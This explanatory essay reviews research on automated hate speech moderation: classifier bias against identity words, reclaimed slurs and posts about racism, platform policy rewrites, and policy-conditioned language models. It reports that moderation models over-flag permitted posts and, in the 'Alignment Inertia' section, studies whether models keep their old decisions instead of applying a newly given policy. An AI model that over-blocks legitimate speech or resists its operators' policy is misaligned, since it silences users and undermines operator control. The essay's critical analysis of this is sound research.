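Google is retiring Perspective, and platforms are turning to language models that can be given a definition and can, in principle, take account of who is speaking. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, November 2026) tested eight such systems on posts that members of the targeted communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory uses of a slur. On the 100 posts containing the n-word, nearly every system's agreement with the annotators was at or below chance, and the highest kappa was 0.04.

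The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because the annotators were asked to suppose that the writer belonged to the group, while the basic prompt given to the models left this out. A model that labeled an ambiguous post as hostile may have done so because it lacked this information. The test also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and some of the systems were built to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

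A second prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use and an instruction to assume that the writer was a member of the community. It resembles the instructions that Sap and colleagues gave their informed workers, and it changed more answers for the n-word than for the other two slurs in the test. Most of those changes brought the answer into line with the annotators' majority for GPT-4o and Gemma 2, but made it worse for Llama 3 and WildChat.

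ShieldGemma, a Google model that scores posts against a written policy, received a different addition, a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. Across all three slurs, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang interpret this as a general drop in sensitivity. The larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests the sentence may also have helped the model tell the two uses apart a little, but it made the model more likely to miss derogatory uses.

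## Which other groups bear the errors?

Besides harmless posts in African American English, classifiers wrongly flag posts that merely name a minority, posts in which members of a group use a slur among themselves, and posts about racism that the writer has experienced. Some of the same groups also get too little protection when others attack them. These errors start at different points between the written policy and the classifier, so they need different remedies.

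### Identity words

An early classifier from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that people had labelled toxic or not toxic. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive others away, which is much broader than hate speech. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

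These two figures are enough to estimate how often a comment containing the word was toxic:

share toxic = frequency in toxic comments × share of all comments that are toxic ÷ frequency in all comments

In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments, so at that rate about 58% of comments containing it would be toxic (0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005).

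| Word | Frequency in toxic comments | Frequency in all comments | Estimated share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The estimates are rough because the published frequencies are rounded, but the differences are large. "Gay" appeared mostly in toxic comments, so the classifier learned to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity. HateCheck's test sentences later exposed this kind of shortcut.

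To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues put 51 identity words into sentence templates such as "I am a [word] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [word]". This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They calculated the false positive rate for each word and added up how far each rate was from the overall rate, so a classifier with the same rate for every word would score zero.

The researchers then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, choosing them so that each word appeared in toxic text about as often as other words do. They also balanced the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. The total gap between each word's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from 74.1 to 52.9, whereas adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly, to 77.7. The total for one classifier tested on 51 words can't exceed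 51, so these figures presumably cover all ten classifiers that the researchers trained for each version. If so, the typical gap for a word fell from about 15 percentage points to 10. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed, and the rate at which the classifier missed toxic sentences did not become more uneven across words.

The remedy helped in practice but did not eliminate the errors. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compares Perspective's first toxicity model with a later one built using this method. The first gave high scores to harmless sentences containing "homosexual", "gay" or "lesbian", and the later one still did, though to a lesser extent. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2019), gave the example of classifiers that called "Some people are gay"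 toxic and "Some people are straight" nontoxic.

A newer audit, *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024), covers more groups. It tested five moderation services, including Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and a version of Llama Guard, on seven datasets. For each of nine groups, it divided the false positive rate on text about the group by the rate on all text. The ratio was above 1 for seven groups, meaning that the services wrongly flagged text about them more often than average. The exceptions were straight people and Christians. The seven included men and white people, so the error also affects some dominant groups.

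The services also tended to flag harmless text for different reasons depending on the group it mentioned. They flagged text about disability as self-harm, text about LGBT people as sexual, and text about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent. A platform that checked only its hate speech filter would therefore miss some of these errors. The ratio shows how unevenly the errors fall, but not how common they are, since a ratio of 2 could mean error rates of 2% and 1% or of 60% and 30%.

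### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the insulted group use among themselves without hostility. Adding harmless examples helps less here, because the same sentence can be friendly from one writer and an attack from another. Sabadin and colleagues report that the four classifiers correctly labeled between 18% and 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs in HateCheck. They also describe a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes of prominent American drag queens. A significant number of the performers' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists, partly because drag queens trade mock insults to cope with real hostility.

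Researchers often propose asking the affected community. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, published in April 2026, 21 annotators from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities judged 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the anti-gay f-word and the b-word. Each annotator worked on a slur aimed at a group they belonged to. They said whether the word was derogatory and whether they would want software to report the post as hate speech, first assuming the writer belonged to the group and then assuming the writer did not.

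The researchers compared the share of annotators who wanted each post reported with the post's "identity attack" score from Perspective. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, and the gap is the average distance between that share and the score, so 0 would be a perfect match.

| | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement: is the word derogatory here? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
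| Agreement: report it if a member wrote it? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Agreement: report it if an outsider wrote it? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |
| Gap from Perspective, member as writer | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Gap from Perspective, outsider as writer | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's scores were close to what the annotators wanted only on the assumption that every writer was outside the group the slur targets. It scored none of these posts below 0.40. For the homophobic f-word, it did about equally badly whether the writers were assumed to be inside or outside the group. One of its largest errors was on a British post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, which used the word as slang for a cigarette.

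Agreement may have been low partly because the researchers gave annotators no training and asked for their personal views instead of supplying a rule. Detailed guidelines might have raised agreement, as they did for other posts. Annotators may even have mostly agreed about the n-word despite its negative alpha, because alpha can be low when one answer dominates. The researchers acknowledge that the annotators, who came from networks of AI researchers, don't represent their communities. But even this fairly uniform group disagreed about what individual posts meant. One annotator took a joke about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another saw only nonsense.

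Chance and Chang reused these posts in their November 2026 audit of eight systems, four of which were models built for moderation. These models' policies treat slurs differently.

| Model | What its policy covers | What it did with reclaimed slurs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Content that demeans or dehumanises people for personal characteristics | Often flagged them, especially the n-word and f-word |
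| ShieldGemma (Google) | Attacks on protected groups, with racial slurs named; allows positive mentions | Flagged too many, but did best of the four |
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | Expressing or promoting hate; harassing anyone | Gave many of them high scores |
| WildGuard (AllenAI) | Hate speech, without a definition | Flagged all of them |

Llama Guard's policy, read literally, does not cover friendly uses of a slur, because they demean nobody, but the model often flagged them. ShieldGemma's policy comes closest to banning slurs outright, yet the model separated friendly from derogatory uses better than the other three did. The wording of a policy was therefore a poor guide to what the model did. Some of the failure comes from the comparison, because Chance and Chang had to count any "harmful" label from WildGuard, a filter for chatbot requests, as labeling the slur derogatory.

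The correct answers also depended on what the annotators assumed. When they assumed that the writer belonged to the group, their answers classified about 59% of the posts as reclaimed. When told to assume nothing about the writer, they called the word derogatory in 58.5% of their answers. A model that saw only the text and called most posts derogatory would have failed the audit, even though the annotators leaned the same way when they assumed nothing. Such a model lacks information about who wrote the post. Platforms have some of this information, but researchers usually remove it before annotation.

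### People who describe racism

Someone who reports a racist insult usually has to repeat or describe it. Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) studied real posts from a social network for neighbours in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including the large language models of the time, disproportionately flagged posts in which users described being targets of racism. Human users also disproportionately flagged these posts, so replacing the software with people would not have solved the problem.

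In an experiment, Lee and colleagues found that seeing such posts suppressed made Black Americans think worse of the online community and of their own place in it, so the harm extends beyond the writer. When the researchers reworded the guidelines on what users should flag, people flagged fewer of these posts, regardless of their politics.

This is encouraging because rewriting a guideline takes little work. It also fits the experiment by Ross and colleagues, in which reading Twitter's rule made people want to ban more tweets. But a classifier trained on the old labels would keep flagging these posts until somebody relabelled them and retrained it.

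Two other studies suggest why software has trouble here. *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) argues that moderation based on toxicity scores has difficulty distinguishing everyday racial slights from posts by people recalling them. *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026) examines "counter-stories" on Reddit, in which people answer a stereotype, for instance by turning it into an account of hard work and sacrifice. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective flagged 9.4% of the counter-stories and did not flag 89.9% of the posts containing stereotypes.

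The second figure means that Perspective flagged 10.1% of the stereotypes, almost the same share as for the replies to them, so its score was nearly useless for telling the two apart. Perspective measures toxicity, though, and a politely worded stereotype may be neither toxic nor a breach of a platform's hate speech policy. The stronger criticism is that it flagged 9.4% of the replies, because a policy like Facebook's 2015 standard explicitly let users repeat hate speech in order to condemn it. A classifier can learn that exception only if the annotation guidelines and training examples include it.

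### Attacks on men and white people

Facebook's moderator rules protected every race and both sexes equally, but datasets differ in which groups they cover. Waseem and Hovy's checklist protects mainly minorities, and DynaHate excludes attacks on white people. HateXplain does cover white people, and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus covers men.

Classifiers often don't follow a definition's choice of which groups to protect. In tests by Khurana and colleagues, classifiers trained on DynaHate flagged attacks on white people anyway, and those trained on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus mostly missed attacks on men. About 65% of the DynaHate posts containing "white" were hateful, which is close to the estimated share of Wikipedia comments containing "gay" that were toxic. The classifiers had therefore probably learned to treat the word "white" itself as a sign of hate, the same kind of shortcut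 as with "gay".

Combining datasets such as HateXplain and DynaHate to get more training data gives a classifier contradictory labels, since an insult to white people is hate speech under HateXplain's definition but not under DynaHate's. Testing on HateCheck won't reveal the problem, because it contains no attacks on dominant groups. A classifier gets the same score whether or not it flags such attacks.

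A researcher who studies harm to minorities has reason to leave dominant groups out of the definition of hate speech, and a company whose policy protects everyone has reason to include them. But if that company trains its classifier on the researcher's labels, it will not be enforcing its own policy.

### Stereotypes about the groups named

Annotators may treat groups differently even when the definition treats them alike. Davani, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes*, used a theory from social psychology in which stereotypes vary in warmth, such as friendliness, and competence, such as intelligence. They asked 857 Americans to rate eight groups, among them women, immigrants, Muslims, Jews and liberals, and then to label 56 posts from the social network Gab that mentioned those groups. All participants saw the same definition, which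 covered attacks on the dignity of any "group of people".

People were slightly less likely to label a post as hate speech when it mentioned a group they considered less competent. Each extra point of perceived competence on an eight-point scale went with 3% more hate speech labels, or about 23% more across the whole scale. Higher perceived competence also went with roughly 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. Perceived warmth made no significant difference. The researchers had picked posts that divided the original annotators, so the effect may be smaller in clear cases.

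Trained annotators showed a different pattern. In the full collection of 27,665 Gab posts, which 18 research assistants labelled, posts about groups stereotyped as more competent were less likely to have "hate speech" as the majority label. Davani and colleagues had no stereotype ratings from these annotators, so they estimated stereotypes by measuring how closely each group's name resembled words for warmth and competence in a model of word meanings built from Wikipedia. They suggest the pattern arose because experts do not regard groups such as white people as targets of hate. Another explanation is that Gab's users attacked those groups less often.

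Finally, they trained a classifier on these labels 100 times, each time testing it on a different fifth of the posts. It wrongly flagged an average of 58% of harmless posts across group names, but the rate was 100% for "bisexual" and 3% for "Buddhist". It missed hate speech most often in posts with the word "homosexual", at a reported rate of 49%. It made both kinds of error more often for groups whose names were further from words for warmth and competence.

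The figures for individual groups are not very reliable. "Non-binary" appeared in only 13 predictions, and since each post was tested about 20 times, these probably all came from one post. Counting repeated tests of a post as separate evidence also makes the statistical results look more certain than they are.

The study also does not show that annotators' stereotypes caused the classifier's errors. The name of a group that people often insult will tend to appear near unpleasant words, on Wikipedia as well as on Gab. Even if no annotator were prejudiced, the name would then score low for warmth and the classifier would learn to treat it as a sign of hate, as happened with "gay" in Dixon and colleagues' study. The experiment with 857 people is better evidence that stereotypes affect labels, but the effect it found was small.

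### Protecting people as targets and as speakers

Some of these errors can be reduced without weakening detection. Dixon and colleagues made their classifier less likely to flag comments just for containing identity words, and it remained about as good at finding toxic comments. The wording of a post about racism often shows that the writer is describing what somebody else did, so a better classifier could exempt the post and still catch the original insult.

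Reclaimed slurs are harder, because the text may contain nothing that separates a friend from an attacker. If a platform removed all 300 posts in the audit, it would delete about 177 that the annotators considered reclaimed and 123 that they did not. If it removed none, the attacks would stay up. (The researchers did not choose the posts at random, so the proportions on a real platform could be quite different.)

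The argument for leaving doubtful posts up is that removing them punishes members of a group for talking to each other, when the policy exists to protect them from attacks. They lose a way of expressing solidarity, and some learn to disguise their words to get past the filter. The experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that other members of the group notice when a platform suppresses these posts.

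One reason to remove reclaimed slurs is that they can hurt members of the group who have never reclaimed them. One trans interviewee in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* regarded the f-word as belonging to gay men and did not use it, but wondered whether removing a post to spare one person would be worth harming others who use the word. Hostile outsiders could also exploit an exemption for reclaimed slurs by pretending to be members. Even without such deception, the exemption that Chance and Chang added to ShieldGemma's policy made the model more likely to miss derogatory uses, although it got better at identifying reclaimed language (F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64).

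Asking more members of the group would help with some of this. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) uses a simulation and judgments from 16,221 people in the United States to argue that groups with too little say in moderation get less protection from posts they find toxic. But if members disagree about reclaimed slurs as much as the 21 annotators did, a larger panel would not produce one view, and a majority vote would again overrule some of the people it was meant to protect.

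A platform could try to predict speakers' race or sexuality, but the April study rejects this because such software would be a tool for surveillance. Letting each user choose a filter avoids that problem but moves the work onto users. A filter that hides the n-word would also hide Black users' friendly uses of it from everyone who turned it on.

Chance and Chang recommend automating decisions only where the meaning doesn't depend on the speaker, and having people review the rest. That seems right for slurs, given how badly the software performed on them. But human review works only if reviewers have more information than the classifier had, including the clues to a writer's identity that Facebook was still withholding from its reviewers in 2020.

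## Can a language model apply the written policy directly, and follow it when it changes?

A label reflects the rule that was in force when somebody assigned it. If a company changes its policy, a classifier trained on the old labels keeps applying the old rule until people relabel the posts and retrain it. According to X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* (2025), the model that detects abuse on X, formerly Twitter, "is trained on abuse violations detected in the past". Some of those violations may date from before a rule change, in which case the model would learn a rule that X has since dropped.

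A policy-conditioned model is meant to avoid this problem. It is a language model that receives the written policy with each post, so a company can change the rule by editing the text. Tests so far show that such models respond to a new rule, but it is hard to tell from these tests whether the models respond correctly.

### Twitter's changes since 2016

Twitter has changed its list of forbidden acts much more than its list of protected categories. According to The Future of Free Speech, the only category added up to early 2023 was caste, in 2020. In the 2017 Rules, Twitter replaced "directly attack" with "harass". By late 2018, a longer policy also banned degrading stereotypes and the targeted misgendering of transgender people.

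Twitter then banned dehumanising language in stages, starting with religion in July 2019. It added age, disability and disease in March 2020, race, ethnicity and national origin that December, and the remaining categories a year later. The company had considered a ban covering all "identifiable groups", but according to X's *Updating our rules against hateful conduct* (2019), people who commented on the proposal found this too broad and wanted to be able to use such language about political groups and hate groups.

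One of Twitter's examples from December 2020 was a tweet calling people of some nationality "maggots". A reviewer might have removed such a tweet years earlier as a direct attack. The Future of Free Speech also found that the policy banned some dehumanising content as early as October 2018, nine months before Twitter announced such a ban. A label's date therefore doesn't reliably show which rule the label was based on.

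In February 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter shortened its hateful conduct policy and moved threats and incitement to a separate policy on violent speech. A call to kill members of a religious group was still forbidden, but it now broke a different rule. Training data that combines "hateful conduct" decisions from before and after the change could therefore contain opposite labels for the same threat. Two months later, according to the advocacy group GLAAD, Twitter dropped the ban on misgendering without announcing it.

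### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

Meta changed its policy more abruptly on 7 January 2025, when it renamed "hate speech" as "hateful conduct" and rewrote much of the text. Fortune (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg cited recent elections as a catalyst. The change log of Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy contains the old and new wording.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the policy | Hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion" | Sentence removed |
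| Calling people mentally ill | Forbidden for every protected category | Allowed "when based on gender or sexual orientation" |
| Arguing that a group should not hold certain jobs | Forbidden | Allowed for military, police and teaching jobs, on grounds of gender, or of sexual orientation if the argument is religious |
| Calling women property, or transgender people "it" | Forbidden by name | Not mentioned |
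| Denying that a group exists | Forbidden by name | Not mentioned |
| "I hate" or "I can't stand" a group | Forbidden by name | Not mentioned |
| Calling a group thieves | In the most severe tier, which also protects migrants | In the second tier, which does not |

A deleted example does not always mean Meta now allows the content. Open Terms Archive counted comparisons of Black people to farm equipment among the newly permitted content, but Meta had only moved that ban to another part of the policy. The Independent reported that the public text summarises the more detailed rules that moderators enforce. Those rules may still cover some of what the public text no longer mentions.

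The new text is also ambiguous in places. Its introduction still says that Meta removes "expressions of contempt or disgust", but the only such expressions now on the list of forbidden content are those suggesting that a group makes the writer sick. "I hate Muslims" fits the introduction but not the list, so a person or model reading the policy carefully could decide either way.

The columns below show what happens to the label for the sentence "migrants are filthy." The first column uses the leaked moderator rules, and the other two use the public policy.

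| Sentence | 2017 | Early 2024 | Since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migrants are filth | Remove | Remove | Apparently allowed |
| Migrants are filthy | Allow | Probably remove | Apparently allowed |
| Mexicans are filthy | Remove | Remove | Remove |

Meta now lists "dirtiness" as an insult in its second tier, which protects people based on national origin but not migrant status. A classifier trained on decisions from 2024 would keep removing the first two sentences. One trained on decisions from 2017 would treat the two differently, although there is no basis for this in the current public policy.

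Researchers' test sets also go out of date when policies change. HateCheck counts plain statements of hatred, such as "I hate immigrants", as hateful. Meta's list of forbidden content used to include such statements when they attacked a fully protected group, such as Muslims, but it no longer does. In 2022, Zheng and colleagues used 41 Facebook guidelines, which included bans on admitting to intolerance and on blaming a group for COVID-19. Neither ban is still in the public text. A model that follows the current policy should leave up some posts that these datasets label hateful.

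### How a policy-conditioned model works

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the input as three pieces of text joined together:

input = instruction + policy + post

The instruction tells the model what to do, such as deciding whether the post breaks the policy. The model then estimates the probability of a violation, and the platform can remove the post or send it to a reviewer if the estimate is high enough. To change the rule, the platform replaces the policy text. It doesn't have to collect new labels or retrain the model, and the new rule applies to the next post.

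The example input in that study also contains the user's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts. These might help a model recognise a reclaimed slur or a quotation that the writer condemns, which is often impossible from the text of a single post. They could also lead the model to treat people differently because of who they seem to be.

Some moderation systems built on language models, such as OpenAI's moderation service, have learned a fixed set of categories instead of taking a policy in the prompt. Chance and Chang tested systems of both kinds on reclaimed slurs and could steer only those that had the policy in the prompt. Even in those systems, a definition changed the models' explanations more than their decisions.

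*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes storing the policy as a library of labeled past cases. The system finds cases similar to a new post and classifies the post by a vote among their labels. A company can change the policy by editing the library, without retraining the model or rewriting prompts, but someone still has to decide which cases the new policy affects and update their labels.

### Training a model to read the policy

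Dave Willner, who oversaw Facebook's early rulebook, later helped build a model for applying such rules. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) argue that an ordinary classifier learns what hate speech tends to look like, and that a language model can do the same even when it is given a policy. To prevent this, they train the model on contradictory examples, in which the same post appears several times with different policies and the correct label depends on the policy, so a model that ignores the policy can't label them all correctly.

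For hate speech and each of six other subjects, the researchers wrote a moderate policy and then four more, ranging from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also made small policy changes, such as removing one group from the protected list, and relabelled the posts.

To find unclear wording, a moderation tool based on GPT-4 labelled posts under each policy and under a paraphrase that another language model had written to keep the same meaning. People checked only the posts on which the labels differed. The policy was revised until the two sets of labels matched closely, with an F1 above 0.9.

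The resulting model, CoPE, has 9 billion parameters and outputs only 0 or 1. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested it on posts and policy variations left out of its training, and on Ethos, a hate speech dataset made by other researchers.

| Model | Precision, own test | Recall, own test | F1, own test | F1, Ethos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE | 89% | 93% | 91% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 78% | 87% | 84% |
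| ShieldGemma | 68% | 98% | 80% | 82% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 88% | 64% | 74% | 83% |

CoPE did best on its makers' own test, which is more relevant than Ethos because the correct label depends on the policy. But the test policies were variations on the training policies, and the same GPT-4-based process produced the labels for both. On Ethos, CoPE's lead disappeared. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which the researchers class as fixed-category models, came within two points of it, so a model can score high on Ethos without being able to follow a new policy.

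The training policies were also easier to apply than a real one, because Chakrabarti and colleagues left out any rule that depends on the writer's intentions or on facts outside the post. Meta allows slurs and quoted hate speech "where the speaker's intention is clear" and "may" remove the post where it is unclear, so some posts have no single correct label. To use CoPE for this rule, a company would first have to specify which words count as evidence of intention, and the model would then apply the rewritten rule.

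### Does a definition bring models closer to the labels?

Paschalides and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with an evaluation called HateDecide, which used four datasets: HateCheck, DynaHate, HateXplain and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Most of the models were "structured decision models", which take a text, a question and a list of possible answers, and choose one of the answers. Six of these models, and CoPE, classified every post twice, once with no definition and once with the dataset's own definition and a description of each label.

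Each of the 28 comparisons covered one model on one dataset. The researchers measured agreement with the labels by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts. The definition significantly improved agreement in eight comparisons (29%) and worsened it in eight. The other 12 were inconclusive.

The definition did affect the six decision models, changing between 2.8% and 28% of their answers. On DynaHate, a small model called Qwen3.5-4B changed its answer on 21% of posts, and two-thirds of those changes were away from the label. The same model gained 10.3 points on HateXplain. CoPE, whose makers trained it to apply whatever policy it receives, agreed with the labels less often on three of the four datasets.

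An earlier study had similar results with older models. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher broke 20 definitions into 14 elements, such as a list of traits or a clause about implicit hate, and recombined them into new definitions. The table gives macro-F1 without a definition and then with the dataset's own definition.

| Model | HateCheck | DynaHate | Measuring Hate Speech |
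|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 84.8 → 76.7 | 72.1 → 73.9 | 75.9 → 74.2 |
| Mistral | 78.6 → 75.1 | 56.1 → 53.8 | 79.1 → 77.1 |
| Flan-T5 | 72.2 → 76.0 | 61.0 → 62.4 | 74.2 → 74.8 |

The dataset's own definition helped in four cases and hurt in five. The researchers suspect that Llama 3 did so well on HateCheck without a definition because its training data included the dataset.

The wording of the definition also affected the results. Llama 3 scored 74.2 with the Measuring Hate Speech definition but 70.7 with the researchers' basic definition, although both contain the same elements. Some clauses had the intended effect. Telling Mistral that offensive content is not always hate speech cut its errors on misleading harmless sentences from 35% to 23%, though it then missed more of the hateful ones.

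Both studies used fairly short definitions, which don't help people much either. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, only detailed guidelines raised annotators' agreement. A model might also do better with full moderator rules and worked examples than with a sentence or two, but neither study tested that.

### One question or several

A definition can also serve as a checklist. Paschalides and colleagues split each definition into questions, such as whether a post targets people for their identity and whether it is abusive, and combined the answers by a fixed rule. For most of the datasets, a post counted as hate only if both answers were yes. This rule resembles Facebook's old formula of a protected category plus an attack.

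Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, were tested with both methods. On the three datasets other than HateCheck, splitting the definition significantly improved agreement in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened it in 11. On HateCheck, it worsened agreement in 3 of 10 comparisons and improved it in none.

Most of the gains went to models that had been flagging too much. One small model had called nearly every comment in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus hateful, and the questions corrected 1,255 of its false positives. In 96% of these, it recognised abuse but decided that the comment did not target anyone's identity. The losses often came from missed hate, since one wrong "no" is enough to clear a hateful post. A model called Decider found 76% of the hateful sentences in HateCheck when asked directly, but only 17% when it had to answer both questions.

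Separate answers still help a person handling an appeal see which part of the rule decided the case, but not whether that answer was correct. Decision models were good at identifying the group mentioned in a HateCheck sentence (all scored above 0.92) but much worse at classifying the kind of attack in DynaHate, where none scored above 0.54. The kind of attack matters under Meta's policy because its two tiers protect different groups.

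### Agreement with labels is not obedience to a policy

Paschalides and colleagues point out that a model can apply a definition correctly and still disagree with the dataset's label, so these results don't necessarily show that models follow definitions badly. The annotators may have misread the definition, relied on their own views or had different instructions. This is a particular risk with HateXplain because the study used a borrowed definition for it.

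The scores of four models, each given the dataset's definition, illustrate the problem.

| Model | HateCheck | DynaHate | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.976 | 0.897 | 0.776 | 0.682 |
| Jev | 0.960 | 0.826 | 0.738 | 0.691 |
| CoPE | 0.936 | 0.826 | 0.641 | 0.676 |
| Decider | 0.730 | 0.586 | 0.677 | 0.801 |

GPT-6 Sol, a large commercial model, is nearly perfect on HateCheck, where researchers wrote each sentence so that the correct label would be obvious. Decider, which has only 2 billion parameters, does poorly there but beats GPT-6 Sol by 12 points on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. This is probably because its labeling tendencies happen to match those of the corpus's annotators, not because it applies definitions better. The annotators were judging real comments and often disagreed with one another.

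A policy change makes the problem worse, because a test on the old labels can favor a model that ignores the new policy. The dataset for *Case as Judge* contains 50,000 posts, and 10,000 of them get a different label when the policy changes. A model that followed the new policy perfectly would match only 80% of the old labels, while one that ignored the change could match all of them. The posts cover moderation in general, and the researchers built the set to study such changes, so a real change might affect a far smaller share.

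The same confusion can arise even when the policy hasn't changed. In the 2026 audit of Twitter, GPT-5.1 flagged far too many tweets, but its instructions were broader than the annotators' rule.

A fair test needs posts labelled under two rules, and it should concentrate on the posts whose label changes from one rule to the other. Chakrabarti and colleagues built such a test but made the labels largely with another language model. Paschalides and colleagues recommend judging the same texts under several definitions, with a separate label for each part of the definition. People would then have to do much of the labelling that policy-conditioned models were supposed to make unnecessary, though only for a test set.

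### Giving models a different rule on purpose

Casanova and colleagues asked nine language models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, to judge samples from five datasets of toxic or hateful posts using definitions that belonged to other datasets. With narrow definitions that required an attack on identity, the models flagged 7 to 12 percentage points fewer posts than the labels did. With broad definitions of toxicity, they flagged 9 to 13 points more. So the models adjusted to the scope of the definition they were given, even when it was the wrong one for the dataset.

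The models' self-reported certainty averaged between 85 and 91 out of 100, whether or not the definition they received belonged to the dataset. A company that accidentally left last year's policy in the prompt could not detect the mistake from these ratings. A high rating can still be reasonable, because a post can clearly break the rule in the prompt even if that rule is the wrong one.

Casanova and colleagues also found that, when models had misclassified posts without a definition, adding the right definition, examples or both corrected only 34.8% of the errors. For errors made with more than 90% confidence, this fell to 20.8%. They argue that models learn a concept of toxicity in training and keep applying it. In support of this, models whose own description of toxicity was closer to a dataset's definition tended to agree better with its labels (a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for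 differences between datasets).

But an "error" here again means a disagreement with a label. For the 2017 tweets, the models received an altered version of the original definition, so some of the uncorrected errors may be correct under that version. On comments about Fox News stories, accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on the definition, and it was highest with the definition for the 2017 tweets, not the one for the comments.

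### Do models resist a new policy?

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tried to measure resistance more directly. They asked two small models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, whether to remove or allow each of 500 tweets from the 2017 dataset, first without a policy and then with one of two rules. The narrower rule required removal only of posts that explicitly dehumanise people for a protected characteristic. The broader rule required removal of anything derogatory or offensive, whatever the writer's intention.

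For the narrower rule, they looked at the tweets that a model had first removed and counted how many it now allowed. For the broader rule, they looked at the tweets it had first allowed and counted how many it now removed. They call every unchanged decision "inertia". Llama left about half of its decisions on these tweets unchanged under each rule.

The measure is seriously flawed because it assumes that the new rule reverses every one of these decisions. But according to the study's own table of correct answers, tweets labelled "hate speech" should stay down under the narrower rule, and tweets labelled "neither" should stay up under the broader one. The measure counted a model as resisting when it correctly kept its decision on such a tweet.

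The study's percentages for each type of tweet let readers recalculate the numbers using only tweets where the model's first decision would be wrong under the new rule.

| Model and new rule | Decisions changed, as published | Decisions changed where the new rule required it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, narrower | 190 of 373 (51%) | 156 of 227 (69%) |
| Llama, broader | 61 of 127 (48%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |
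| Mistral, narrower | 304 of 414 (73%) | 222 of 265 (84%) |
| Mistral, broader | 50 of 86 (58%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |

The published figures greatly understate how often the models followed the new rule, though Llama still disallowed nearly a third of the tweets that the narrower rule permitted. Under the broader rule, 62 of the 66 Llama decisions counted as resistance were correct, because they left up tweets labelled "neither".

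The corrected figures still don't count as mistakes the 34 tweets labelled "hate speech" that Llama allowed under the narrower rule. The study had counted these as successes, although its own table required their removal. That table is itself doubtful, because the 2017 definition covers insults that don't dehumanise anyone, which the narrower rule would allow. Measuring exactly how well the models followed the narrower rule would require labels made under that rule.

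The flaw also explains a surprising result from retraining. Barreto and colleagues trained each model on 1,500 examples labelled according to the new policy. For Llama under the broader rule, the share of changed decisions fell from 48% to 21%, which they interpret as more resistance. But the training examples included "neither" tweets marked as allowed, so Llama learned to leave such tweets up, and they account for nearly all of the drop. On the 28 tweets that it should have removed, Llama did only slightly worse than before, changing 22 decisions instead of 24.

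The baseline may also be flawed. The study prints a single baseline prompt for both tweets and medical misinformation, with an instruction to review a "health claim". If the models received that wording with the tweets, their baseline decisions are a poor guide to how they normally treat hate speech.

### What it costs to ask a model

In HateDecide, GPT-6 Sol cost $1.18 per 1,000 sentences, and Jev, the best of the decision models on HateCheck, cost 3 cents. Checking 90 million tweets, roughly a day's worth in the eight languages of the Twitter audit, would cost about $106,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $3,000 with Jev. These figures are for short texts and short definitions. A company that sent its full moderator rules with every post would probably pay more, because the model would have much more text to process.

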